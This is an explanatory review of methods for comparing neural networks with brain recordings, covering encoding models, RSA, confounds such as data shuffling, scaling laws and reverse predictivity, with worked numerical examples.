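Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

They repeat this with different test sentences and for every voxel, then average the results.

The first term is the prediction error, and the second is a penalty on large weights, with strength λ. The penalty matters because a network usually has more units than the experiment has sentences. One layer of GPT-2 XL has 1,600 units, while the two experiments in a popular dataset used 384 and 243 sentences. With that many weights to adjust, a regression without a penalty can fit the training responses exactly, including the noise, and then predict new responses badly.

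Suppose a single unit has activity −1, 0 and 1 for three sentences, and the voxel's responses are −2, 0 and 2. Without a penalty, the best weight is 2. With λ = 2, it shrinks to 4/(2 + 2) = 1. Researchers choose λ by trying several values on part of the training data, so the test sentences don't influence the choice.

A common score for the predictions is the share of variance they explain:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

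Here ŷ is the prediction for a test sentence and ȳ is the average response in the training data. If the network predicts 2, 3 and 4 for real responses of 1, 3 and 5, and the training average is 3, the squared errors add up to 2 for the predictions and 8 for the average, so R² is 0.75. R² is negative if the network predicts worse than the average does.

Even a perfect model could not score 1, because a voxel responds a little differently each time a person reads the same sentence. Researchers estimate how much of the variance is repeatable, for instance by checking how well one set of responses predicts another. They call this repeatable share the noise ceiling and divide the model's score by it. If a network explains 0.30 of the variance and the ceiling is 0.60, they report 50 per cent.

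Some researchers calculate that percentage from correlations instead of shares of variance. A correlation of 0.3 under a ceiling of 0.6 gives 50 per cent, but in terms of variance it is 0.09 out of 0.36, or 25 per cent. The percentage is also unstable when the ceiling is low. A score of 0.03 is 75 per cent of a ceiling of 0.04 but only 50 per cent of a ceiling of 0.06, and it may be unclear from noisy data which ceiling is right.

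### Comparing two tables of distances

RSA compares a brain with a network without fitting any weights. Researchers measure the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of stimuli, once in the brain and once in the network, and correlate the two lists of distances.

The three-unit network represented three of its animals as (5, 4, 4), (−1, 4, 4) and (5, 7, 7). The distance between the first and second is 6, between the first and third 4.2, and between the second and third 7.3. Suppose the corresponding distances between patterns in a brain region are 1.1, 0.9 and 1.6. The distances differ, but their order is the same in both systems, so a rank correlation gives a perfect score of 1. The comparison works even though the network has three units and the brain region has thousands of voxels.

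The two measures respond differently when the systems differ:

| Difference between network and brain | Effect on the encoding score | Effect on the RSA score |
|---|---|---|
| The same features, mixed differently across units and neurons | None | None |
| One feature is much weaker in the network | Small, unless the penalty prevents large weights | Usually lower |
| The network has many features that the brain region lacks | Small, unless they cause overfitting | Usually lower |
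| Different features that always vary together in the stimuli | None | None, if they produce the same distances |

The second row applies to the earlier example of a network that stored size only weakly. A regression could compensate with large weights, but animals that differed only in size would end up closer together. Researchers can handle the difference in the third row by also running the regression in reverse, to predict the network from the brain. Neither measure can detect the difference in the last row, however good the recordings are.

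### Red circles and blue squares

Two systems can have a perfect RSA score of 1 with no content in common. For example, one system might represent only colour and the other only shape. An experimenter shows both of them two red circles and two blue squares. In the colour system, the distance between objects of the same colour is 0, and the distance between a red object and a blue one is 1. The distances in the shape system are the same, because every red object is a circle and every blue one is a square.

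A red square separates them:

| Pair | Distance in the colour system | Distance in the shape system |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle and blue square | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle and red square | 0 | 1 |
| Blue square and red square | 1 | 0 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.5.

An encoding model fails in the same way. On the original objects, the colour system's activity would perfectly predict the firing of a neuron that responds only to squares. Testing on held-out objects would not reveal the mistake, because they would also be red circles and blue squares.

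### A network that looks at one pixel

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, tested how far this problem extends. Their first simulation compared two systems on two clusters of points in a plane. One system was sensitive to the straight-line distance between points, and the other to the angle between them as seen from the origin. With clusters centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1), both systems told the clusters apart, and the systems' tables of similarities were highly correlated. With clusters centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are equally far apart but lie in the same direction from the origin, the correlation was low. The score changed because the stimuli changed, while the systems stayed the same.

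They then trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs from ten categories, such as dogs and ships, and measured the distances between the categories in its activity. They trained other networks on the same photographs with one pixel added to each, in a position that revealed the category. These networks learned to rely entirely on the pixel, classifying the photographs perfectly when it was present and no better than chance when it was missing.

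For one of these networks, Dujmović and colleagues arranged the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them resembled the distances between categories in the ordinary network. When the test photographs contained the pixel, that network's RSA score with the ordinary network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. Networks trained on other arrangements of the pixel scored much lower.

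The same method worked with recordings from macaque IT cortex for photographs in eight categories. The team trained networks to rely on a small white patch, and arranged its positions so that the distances between them matched the distances in the monkeys' activity. These networks matched the monkey data as well as a network trained normally on photographs did.

That result shows only that such a match is possible, since the team had copied the arrangement from the monkeys. The test was also coarse, because eight categories give only 28 distances to compare. In the last simulation, which is more worrying, the team used photographs of bodies, faces and objects, and placed the pixels without looking at the brain data. They put the pixels for living things near one another, and the pixels for faces closer together still. Networks that relied on these pixels matched scans of human IT cortex as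 well as a normally trained network did, while networks with randomly placed pixels matched significantly less well.

Real photographs have the same kind of hierarchy. Dogs resemble cats more than ships in outline, colour and texture, so a system that used any one of these features might get a high similarity score with a system that used another. Dujmović and colleagues have not shown that this explains any published match between brains and networks, and they say it would be hard to find the responsible feature in natural photographs.

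Some philosophers and scientists would reply that a representation is nothing but its similarity to other representations in the same system. On that view, the colour and shape systems do represent the first four objects in the same way. But the two systems still differ on the red square, so even on this view, a match on one set of stimuli doesn't show that the systems match in general.

### Testing on the neighbours of the training data

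A poor choice of test data can also inflate an encoding model's score. Brain responses to consecutive sentences tend to be similar, partly because the signal in a scanner changes slowly. If a voxel's responses to three sentences in a passage are 4.0, 4.2 and 4.4, anyone who knows the first and third responses can guess the second without reading the sentence. Researchers give a model this advantage when they shuffle the sentences before dividing them into training and test sets.

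*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi et al., 2026) found that shuffling had affected one of the most cited studies in the field, *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf et al., 2021). The 2021 study compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. It reported that GPT-2 XL accounted for all the explainable variance in one dataset, that networks better at predicting the next word also predicted the brain recordings better, and that even untrained networks did surprisingly well.

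To measure the effect of shuffling, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that contained no words. It gave each sentence, word or stretch of story its own unit, then blurred the units' activity so that neighbours within the same passage, sentence or story overlapped. With shuffled data, this baseline predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL or better. When they held out whole passages, sentences or stories, the baseline scored zero by design. GPT-2 XL's score also fell, but stayed significantly above the baseline's.

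Shuffling also changed which networks and layers looked best. In the dataset of short passages, the early and late layers of GPT-2 XL did best with shuffled data, and the middle layers did best without shuffling. Without shuffling, among networks that take context into account, there was no longer a link between how well a network predicted words and how well it predicted brain activity. Networks that read from left to right also lost their advantage over those that read in both directions. Part of that advantage had come from using only the activity at the last token to represent a whole sentence, which put networks that read in both directions at a disadvantage.

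The next step was to see how much a few simple features could explain. Hadidi and colleagues used the position of a sentence or word and, in the two fMRI datasets, the number of words in each sentence or short stretch of story. For the short passages, they added GloVe, an older method that gives a word the same vector in every context. They calculated how much of a network's success these features accounted for:

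share = 1 − (R²_both − R²_simple) / R²_network

Suppose the simple features explain 0.08 of the variance, the network 0.10, and the two together 0.11. The network adds 0.03 to what the simple features explain. That is 30 per cent of the network's score, so the simple features account for the other 70 per cent.

| Recordings | Share of GPT-2 XL's score from the baseline without words (shuffled) | Share of GPT-2 XL's score from simple features (not shuffled) | Share of untrained GPT-2 XL's score from position and word count (not shuffled) |
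|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, ten people reading short passages | Over 80% | Over 85% | Over 98% |
| Electrodes, five people reading 52 sentences | Over 50% | Over 80% | Over 98% |
| fMRI, five people listening to eight stories | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Over 98% |

The last column undermines the idea that the transformer design makes a network brain-like before training. An untrained network evidently carries information about a word's position and the number of words, and that information was enough to produce its score in these recordings.

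The results for trained networks are harder to interpret. When position and language both predict the same activity, the calculation attributes it to position, but position may be a proxy for something linguistic. In the electrode recordings, activity rises from word to word, and the scientists who collected them took this as a sign that the brain was building up the meaning of the sentence. A network that tracked this process would get almost no credit for it under this calculation. Small datasets also favour simple models, because large models overfit more easily. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

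### Nastase's reply

Samuel Nastase, who had argued for a shared code in language, reviewed the preprint in *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025). Nastase called the preprint "unequivocally correct" about certain mistakes in earlier work and agreed that researchers should basically never shuffle data of this kind. Nastase worried mainly that readers would take the criticism as a judgment on encoding models in general.

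Many studies had avoided the mistake. Nastase checked several and found that those by Caucheteux, King and colleagues held out continuous stretches of the recordings. Huth's group typically tested on an entirely new story, and Toneva's separated the data by scanner run. Hasson's group, with which Nastase has worked, also held out continuous stretches, including in the Whisper study. Nastase admits that his selection is biased, but Hadidi and colleagues found shuffled data in only one of 28 language studies that used other datasets.

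Nastase also thinks the three datasets are unusual. They are small, and two of them consist of isolated sentences or short passages, which may give a language model little context to use. Schrimpf and colleagues had selected regions that respond more to sentences than to lists of non-words. Such regions may stay uniformly active throughout a sentence, whereas an encoding model needs activity that varies with the content. In larger studies, including one that scanned about 100 people, networks that predicted words better did predict brain activity better.

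The preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, concluded that theoretically interesting connections on the three datasets were "driven largely by fragile methodologies and overlooked confounds". The published paper is more cautious, limiting its conclusions to those datasets and listing studies that avoid the problems. Nastase also spotted a small data leak in the preprint's own analysis, which rescaled the network's activity using the training and test data together. The published version rescales it using the training data alone.

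So the criticism defeats several specific claims from 2021, but it does not show that language models generally predict the brain for trivial reasons. The larger studies are better evidence on that question if they control for position and word rate. Many have controlled for word rate since 2016, but few have controlled for position.

### When the best-fitting network is the wrong one

Even with clean data, the network with the highest score may not be the one most like the brain. We can't check this directly because we don't know which network is most like the brain. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) therefore ran simulations in which they knew the correct answer.

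They used human judgements of photographs. In each trial, a person had seen three objects and picked the odd one out. Avitan and Golan took twenty vision networks and fitted a linear transformation to each one, so that it predicted 4.5 million of these judgements as well as possible. If S_bc is the similarity between the transformed activity vectors for objects b and c, the probability of choosing a is

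P(a) = exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)]

The constant T controls how random the network's answers are. If T is 1, the similarity between a cat and a dog is 2, and the similarity of each to a spoon is 1, the network picks the spoon as the odd one out 58 per cent of the time. Avitan and Golan set T so that the networks were as inconsistent as people, whose answers match the majority of other people's answers 67.8 per cent of the time.

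Avitan and Golan then used each network in turn to generate artificial judgements in place of the human participants' judgements. For each set of judgements, they tested all twenty networks, including the one that had generated it. They fitted a new transformation from scratch for each network and checked which network best predicted judgements about new images.

With a few thousand training judgements, the network that had produced the data scored highest less than 20 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance. With 100,000, typical of a small experiment, it scored highest less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million, the figure stayed below 80 per cent, and it levelled off at about 70 per cent when the team added ten more candidates.

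The errors were systematic. One network, a version of CLIP that had learned to match images with text, was often chosen as the best match when another network had produced the data. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights did not help. Errors were more likely when the network behind the data had needed a large transformation to resemble people, or when its transformed activity varied along many dimensions. Presumably such a network has more to relearn in each simulated experiment than a rival that starts closer to human judgements.

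Restricting the transformation made the right network easier to identify but made all the networks less accurate at predicting people's judgements. A researcher who chooses the method that gives the most accurate predictions will therefore tend to choose one that is poor at telling networks apart.

These figures apply to judgements about objects and to one set of networks. Recordings from many neurons or voxels contain more information per trial, which might make identification easier, but their noise might make it harder. In one respect the simulations were easier than a real comparison with the brain, because the right answer was always among the candidates, whereas no existing network is the human visual system.

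### Four tests that no language model passed

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, proposes a much stricter standard called L-PACT. To count as aligned with the brain, a language model has to pass four tests:

1. Its activity must predict new brain recordings better than simple features do, and better than every one of a set of demanding controls.
2. Its pattern of success across electrodes or sensors must resemble the pattern of relations between those sites in the brain, more closely than a control's pattern does.
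3. Removing a particular kind of information from the model, such as how surprising each word is, must selectively harm the prediction of the brain activity associated with it.
4. Its score must be high enough relative to the agreement between brain recordings, and researchers must ignore that comparison if the agreement is below 0.1.

The controls included random numbers with the same dimensions as the model's activity, the model's real activity shifted in time, and its activity for text with the words reordered. Jia applied the tests to small language models (up to 1.7 billion parameters) and to three collections of recordings from people following films, a podcast or stories. Of the 146 combinations that went through the full procedure, none passed any test. In every case, at least one control did as well as the model.

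Jia also checked that the procedure could detect a real match. When Jia replaced the language model with brain activity from one recording session, that activity passed a version of the second test in 744 of 864 comparisons in the film data. An artificial signal that Jia planted passed all four tests.

A complete failure under such a strict procedure is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model and eight controls were equally good and differed only by noise, the model would come first one time in nine. Some of the controls also preserve much of the information in the language. A model given the right words in the wrong order still has information about their meanings, so failing to beat it does not show that a match has nothing to do with language. In the podcast data, recordings from other people's brains also failed the second test overall, so it is hard to count a language model's failure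 on that test against it.

Jia also reports positive raw correlations in only 35 of the first test's 414 comparisons, so the predictions may have been too weak from the start. Of the 146 final combinations, 134 came from one dataset, which used magnetic recordings.

A month later, Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, reported a milder result from the same three collections. In the film and podcast data, a language model predicted better than the matched controls in 67 of 432 comparisons. The advantage appeared only in certain cases and was not consistent across participants. The change from none to 67 does not measure an improvement, because the two papers count different sets of comparisons, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the details of the analysis.

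### Controls for a sound comparison

Test data must be separate from training data in content as well as in time. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026) points out that the same words or sentences can recur across people and recording sessions, so a random split may put one recording of a sentence in the training set and another in the test set. It proposes keeping all recordings of the same stimulus in the same set. Nastase also recommends harder tests, such as predicting responses to words that never appeared in training, or the responses of new people.

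A trained network should also have to score higher than an untrained copy of itself. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026) shows how much this comparison matters. Parra trained 25 copies of a small GPT-2 network, five on simple English stories and the rest on computer code in four forms, from Python to machine code. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual brain responses, averaged across the network's layers.

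| Brain data | Untrained | Trained on code | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, short passages (243 sentences) | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| fMRI, 1,000 separate sentences | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| fMRI, spoken stories | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Electrodes, single words in sentences | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

On the 1,000 sentences, the untrained network reached 84 per cent of the score of the network trained on English. Training on code added nothing, so the score of 0.266 for code is not evidence that learning to program makes a network more like the brain's language system. Training on English helped in the first two datasets, where it beat code by a clear margin. Its advantage over the untrained networks was about as large, but Parra had only three of them, and the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

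RSA results were similar for the 243 sentences, where the correlation peaked at 0.14 for networks trained on English and never exceeded 0.07 for those trained on code. But for a second set of passages and for the electrode data, the networks trained on machine code had the highest RSA scores. Those scores don't show that the brain reads sentences as machine code, and the reversal is a good reason to report several datasets and more than one measure.

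Researchers can also remove a suspected confound from the network. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) compares scores with and without the network's explicit information about word position. The best scores without it were nearly as high, although the networks may have derived position from the text. Parra similarly removed familiar vocabulary by replacing every content word in the English training stories with an invented one. The resulting networks predicted brain activity about as well as before, so their success did not depend on having seen the words in the test sentences.

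None of these controls separates features that always occur together in the stimuli. That requires stimuli that combine the features differently, such as Geirhos and colleagues' image of a cat with the skin of an elephant, which separates shape from texture. Dujmović and colleagues recommend experiments that vary such features independently, along with stimuli on which the candidate networks disagree. Avitan and Golan suggest first simulating the whole comparison with artificial data at a realistic level of noise. If the right network does not score highest in the simulation, the experiment needs different stimuli or a less flexible measure before anyone collects data from people.

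## Whether more capable networks become more like the brain

If brains and networks are converging on one representation, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis suggests, networks should match the brain better as they become more capable. Mineault (2026) points out in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* that if this were literally true, neuroscientists could simply wait for AI models to improve, because the models would converge on the brain anyway. Most of the evidence comes from vision, where researchers can compare hundreds of networks with recordings from the same few brain areas.

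### Scaling up vision networks

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 image classifiers from scratch, varying their design, their size and the number of training images. They gave each network two kinds of score, both with a maximum of 1. The neural score measured how well a linear map from the network's activity predicted recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT cortex in monkeys. The behavioural score measured whether the network confused the same objects as primates did, across 240 images. They then fitted a curve to each:

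behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

Here C is the amount of computation that went into training, in units of 10¹³ operations. As C grows, the last term in each formula shrinks towards zero, so the behavioural score approaches 1 but the neural score approaches only 0.48. The curves give these values:

| Training computation | Behavioural score | Neural score |
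|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ operations | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 10¹⁹ operations | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10²¹ operations | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Any prediction about perfect behaviour requires a long extrapolation, though. By the same formula, even a behavioural score of 0.9 would take about 10³² operations, far more than anyone has used to train a network.

Adding training images helped more than adding parameters. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that someone with ten times the computation should use about five times as many images and a network only twice as large. The network's design mattered mainly when images were scarce. CORnet-S, a recurrent network inspired by the visual system, scored well after little training while vision transformers scored poorly, but the gap closed with more images.

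*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) reports the same levelling-off in eight datasets, ranging from electrode recordings in macaques to fMRI and scalp recordings in people. Popular networks such as DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP reached similar scores despite large differences in size and training data.

Further training on brain recordings, alternating with ordinary image classification, did raise the scores. The gains were modest, but they carried over to other datasets and kept growing with more recordings. The plateau therefore seems to come from what the networks learn to do rather than from a limit on what they can represent.

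The larger gains came from using more brain data to fit the map between network and brain, without changing the network. Each doubling of the data added roughly the same amount to the score. Part of the gap between a network's score and the noise ceiling must therefore come from the small size of brain datasets, so a neural score of 0.48 doesn't mean that the network lacks half of what the brain represents.

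### The most accurate networks

Other studies find a decline instead of a plateau. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared networks with primates on three benchmarks and found that the match stopped improving, and in some cases got worse, as networks reached or passed human accuracy. According to Mineault, the match with both neurons and human judgements begins to decline when a network's first guess is right for more than about 70 per cent of images.

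The declining match with human judgements is hard to reconcile with Gokce and Schrimpf's rising behavioural scores. Linsley and colleagues suspect that accurate networks use different visual strategies from primates. A network could use different strategies and still confuse the same objects that people do, and Gokce and Schrimpf's behavioural score measures only those confusions.

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compared only the activity that helps tell categories apart. For each pair of categories, such as cars and planes, they found the axis that best separated the two in a system's activity and measured each image's position along it. Images near the middle are hard to assign to either category. They then correlated the positions of the same images in two systems. Two systems can both sort every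 image correctly and still have a low correlation, for example if cars seen from the front fall near the middle in one system and dark cars fall near the middle in the other.

The correlation between two macaques, based on neurons in V4 and IT cortex, was 0.57. The 43 networks trained only on ImageNet had an average correlation of 0.29 with the macaques, and the more accurate networks tended to have lower correlations (r = −0.70). Networks trained on larger datasets did not have higher correlations with the macaques.

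Qian and colleagues also tested networks whose training set included adversarial images. These networks correlated at 0.69 with one another but only 0.27 with the macaques, so networks can evidently become more alike without becoming more like the brain.

Qian and colleagues always used the last layer before the output, whereas researchers usually choose whichever layer best matches the brain area. Using only the last layer is a weakness because, in a very accurate network, that layer may be more specialised for ImageNet's categories than earlier layers.

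### Dimensions that many networks share

A network's overall score can stay flat even if part of the network matches the brain closely. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, searched for such a part by scoring more than 200,000 dimensions of network activity one at a time:

1. They described the activity of each layer by its principal components, ranked by variance.
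2. For 872 photographs, they tried to predict each component from the activity of another network with a linear map, and correlated the predictions with the real values on held-out photographs.
3. They repeated this with every other network in the set. The median correlation is the component's universality.
4. They predicted the same component from the fMRI scans of eight people who had seen the same photographs. The mean correlation is the component's brain similarity.

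If four other networks predict a component with correlations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, its universality is the median, 0.8. Using the median prevents one unusual network from lowering the result.

Chen and Bonner applied this to 20 copies of one network with different random starting weights, 19 networks with different designs, and nine networks trained on different tasks, such as naming objects or solving jigsaw puzzles. In all three sets, most components scored near zero on both universality and brain similarity, and a small group scored high on both. The correlation between the two measures was 0.61 to 0.68. Hardly any components were similar to the brain but appeared in only a few networks, although many should be if a particular design or task is what makes a network brain-like.

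Universal components also tend to have high variance. When Chen and Bonner controlled for each component's rank, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.40, so variance accounts for much, but not all, of the link.

The universal components reflected what images depict, not just their brightness or edges. Chen and Bonner measured the distances between images along the 100 most universal components of the next-to-last layer, and compared them with the distances between vectors for the images' captions. The correlation was 0.37, compared with zero for the 100 least universal components. Untrained networks also shared components with one another, but in their late layers these mainly reflected coarse features such as gradients of light. Overall, the components shared by untrained networks matched the brain less well than those shared by trained ones.

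Chen and Bonner then reduced each network to its five or ten most universal components and ran an ordinary RSA. The trained networks' scores against the visual cortex did not fall, and on average rose slightly.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports a related result for recordings from the IT cortex of two macaques that saw 22,248 images. It summarised each of 162 networks with 50 dimensions, and the networks with more universal dimensions predicted the recordings better (r = 0.74).

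These findings support a limited form of convergence, in which networks and brains share a small core of representations. They also show that most of what a network represents lies outside that core.

### Predicting the network from the brain

An encoding model can score well even if the network represents a great deal that the brain region lacks. For example, a region's neurons might carry only danger and size, while a network has one unit each for danger, size, background colour and picture graininess. A linear map from the network to the region would predict every neuron perfectly by giving the last two units zero weight. A linear map in the other direction would recover only two of the four units, so on average it would explain half of their variance.

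Muzellec and Kar compared the two directions in *Reverse Predictivity* (2025), using recordings from macaque IT cortex. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in March 2026. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the images included 1,320 pictures of ten objects, such as a bear, a face and a chair, against natural, indoor or outdoor backgrounds. Another 300 showed the same objects in other styles, such as outlines and drawings. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), their earlier conference abstract, mentions 288 recording sites in two macaques and 45 tasks, enough for every pair of the ten objects.

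Networks with high forward scores explained about 50 per cent of the variance in the neurons' responses, but the neurons could not predict many of the units in those networks. When Muzellec and Kar used one monkey's neurons to predict the other's, prediction worked equally well in both directions.

The comparison between monkeys is important because 288 sites are a tiny sample of IT cortex. If the sample had been too small to recover another system's features, it should also have failed to recover the other monkey's neurons. The brain may still carry the features in the unpredictable units, either in other visual areas or in IT cortex in a form that a linear map misses. The macaque's face patches have already shown that failing to decode something is weak evidence that it is absent.

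Muzellec and Kar call the units that IT cortex predicts well "common" and the others "unique". The common units are also more relevant to behaviour. In the conference abstract, the best-predicted tenth of units was better than the worst-predicted tenth at predicting how well macaques and 80 human participants told the objects apart. The underlying asymmetry appeared in several designs, from the early image classifier AlexNet to a vision transformer. Similarly, the neurons in one monkey that the other monkey's neurons predicted best were also better at predicting human behaviour.

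According to York University, Kar argues that networks that fail the reverse test are not good hypotheses about the brain. That seems too strong, since a network could compute the shared features much as the brain does and also compute others. But researchers who want to learn about the brain from a network would do well to start with its common units.

### Making the two directions more equal

Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, found the same asymmetry with a different set of IT recordings and tried to reduce it. They changed how quickly variance falls from one principal component of a network to the next. The variance of the nth component is roughly proportional to 1/n^α, so the tenth component has a tenth of the variance of the first when α is 1, and about 3 per cent when α is 1.5.

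When Kostousov and colleagues trained a network with a penalty that pushed α up, the share of variance in the network's units that the brain explained (R) rose from 12 to 29 per cent. They combined R with the share of variance in the brain that the network explained (F) in a single score, 2FR/(F + R), which rose from about 20 to 31 per cent.

They describe the loss in forward prediction as modest, but their figures imply that forward prediction fell from roughly 60 per cent to roughly 33 per cent. Reverse prediction was best when α was between 1.2 and 1.6, although Mineault cites studies that found values of about 1 in the primary visual cortex of mice and macaques. The intervention may have worked mainly by removing dimensions that the brain does not share, without adding shared ones.

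### A small shared core among many private dimensions

Five components are enough for a good RSA score even though many units have no counterpart in the brain. Mineault's explanation is that RSA mainly reflects the directions with the most variance. A network can have many weak dimensions that the brain doesn't share without much effect on the score.

Suppose a brain region has only five dimensions, and a network has the same five, each with a variance of 10, plus 100 private dimensions, each with a variance of 0.1. The shared dimensions make up 5 per cent of the network's dimensions but 83 per cent of its variance. If all the dimensions vary independently and follow a bell curve, the squared distances between stimuli in the network will correlate at 0.999 with those in the brain region, even though activity in the brain region predicts only five of the network's 105 dimensions.

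This does not fully explain Muzellec and Kar's result, because they predicted individual units. If every unit mixed all 105 dimensions in proportion to their variance, the brain region would explain 83 per cent of the variance in each unit. Many units can be unpredictable only if the private dimensions are concentrated in particular units, presumably ones whose activity varies relatively little. Chen and Bonner's data support the main point more directly, since most of the components they tried to predict from brain scans scored near zero.

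Mineault suggests that many private dimensions are brittle features, which help a network on its training images but generalise badly. He cites as evidence Muzellec and Kar's finding that adversarially trained networks are easier to predict from the brain. Qian and colleagues found that adversarial training did not bring networks closer to macaques, but the two results are compatible, because the training might remove brittle features without making the features that separate cars from planes any more like the brain's.

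### The same choice for different reasons

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) compared human judgements with those of an image classifier, VGG-16. They used 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices, of the kind that Avitan and Golan used, and simulated 20 million choices from the network's activity. For each set, they derived a short list of dimensions, such as "round" or "food-related", that best accounted for the choices. The list had 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

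People and the network were moderately similar overall (r = 0.55). A few pairs of dimensions matched closely (r up to 0.80), and the rest matched less well. Mahner and colleagues needed 40 of the network's dimensions to account for 95 per cent of the similarity, far more than Chen and Bonner's five or ten. This may be partly because the two teams divided up the activity differently. Mahner and colleagues required each object to have only a few active dimensions, which favours narrow properties, while a principal component can combine many properties at once.

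The human dimensions were mostly about meaning, while more of the network's dimensions were about appearance or a mixture of the two. Four other networks showed the same bias. Even dimensions that seemed to match could differ in detail. For example, the network's "animal" dimension was weak for some animals and strong for some cages and wire mesh.

In a sizeable share of cases, people and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions. Given a dog, a bear and a spoon, for example, a person might pick the spoon as the odd one out because the other two are animals, while the network might pick it because the other two are brown and furry. Measuring how often they agree would not detect this difference.

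CLIP had a smaller bias towards appearance, so training on text as well as images may narrow this gap. Mahner and colleagues also point out that people may rely more on appearance when they recognise an object at a glance than when they judge which objects belong together.

### Relations among brain regions

A network can match several brain regions individually and still get the relations among them wrong. To test for this, Höfling et al. (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, measure each region's similarity to every other region and call the resulting profile the region's alignment pattern. A network layer that can stand in for a region should have roughly the same profile. If a region's similarity to three others is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, a layer that scores 0.5 with all three fails the test, even if it matches the region itself well.

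Höfling et al. applied the test to fMRI scans of people watching videos. By the usual scores, many different networks matched the brain about equally well. The alignment patterns were very stable across people, but even top-ranked networks often failed to reproduce them. Networks with equal scores also differed sharply. Höfling et al. conclude that the usual scores may be enough for choosing a tool that predicts brain activity, but that a claim about similar computation needs stronger evidence.

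*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) also uses other brains as the standard. It compares networks with brains using the kind of map that relates one animal's brain to another's. Its results favour networks whose units have positions on a sheet, like neurons in the cortex. It also reports that a map can both predict brain activity accurately and help identify the right mechanism.

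### Whether networks converge on one another

The Platonic hypothesis was first a claim about networks, and some of the evidence for that claim has weakened too. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* identifies two ways larger networks can look more alike without being more alike. Measures that compare all the distances or dot products tend to give higher scores to networks with more units, even when their activity is unrelated. Larger networks also have more layers, so the best match among all pairs of layers is more likely to be high by chance.

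The correction is to shuffle one network's activity, so that its response to one picture is paired with the other network's response to a different caption, and to recalculate the score many times. Let τ be the score that shuffled data exceed only about 5 per cent of the time. The corrected score is

(s − τ)/(1 − τ)

where s is the original score, and it is zero if s is below τ. Suppose two large networks score 0.40 and τ is 0.30, while two small ones score 0.25 and τ is 0.10. The corrected scores are 0.14 for the large networks and 0.17 for the small ones, so the order reverses.

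The researchers applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks, following the procedure of Huh and colleagues. Before the correction, a standard measure of overall similarity rose with the language network's ability (r = 0.86). Afterwards, the correlation fell to 0.45, and similarity no longer rose systematically with size.

Agreement on a different measure still rose with the language network's ability after the correction, with a correlation of about 0.85. For each item, this measure compares the ten most similar items in each network and counts how many are the same. With 1,024 items, two unrelated networks would share about 1 per cent of these neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues reported a score of 0.16 on this measure, which means that fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched on average. That is well above chance but far from a common representation.

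As networks become more capable, their representations therefore seem to become more similar in which things are close neighbours, but not in how far apart things are. The researchers call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They tested only networks, but their result matters for comparisons with brains because RSA depends on distances.

### Whether shared training data explains the convergence

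Networks might share dimensions simply because they have trained on similar photographs, and the choice of training images does affect how well a network matches the brain. In Gokce and Schrimpf's study, the projected maximum scores for that match were 0.46 for networks trained on ImageNet and 0.48 for those trained on EcoSet, both broad collections of objects. Networks trained on photographs of places fell below the trend for those two collections, and training on handwritten digits hardly improved the match.

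Networks do not need to have trained on the same photographs to share dimensions. Chen and Bonner acknowledge that their main sets of networks had a "shared visual diet", so they ran a preliminary test on networks of one design trained on separate collections of objects, complex scenes, faces or places. These networks still shared some dimensions strongly, and those dimensions were again the most similar to the brain. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* also reports that universal dimensions arise across different training datasets.

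Networks might match the brain because experimenters test both on the same kind of picture. A shared training set can't explain the match, since macaques and people did not learn to see from ImageNet. People tend to photograph recognisable things from convenient angles, and experimenters show similar photographs to networks, people and monkeys. Whatever varies most across such photographs will probably affect the responses of any system that processes them reasonably well. Chen and Bonner's untrained networks illustrate this, because they share dimensions without having learned anything. These networks match the brain less well than trained ones do, so the test images are only part of the explanation.

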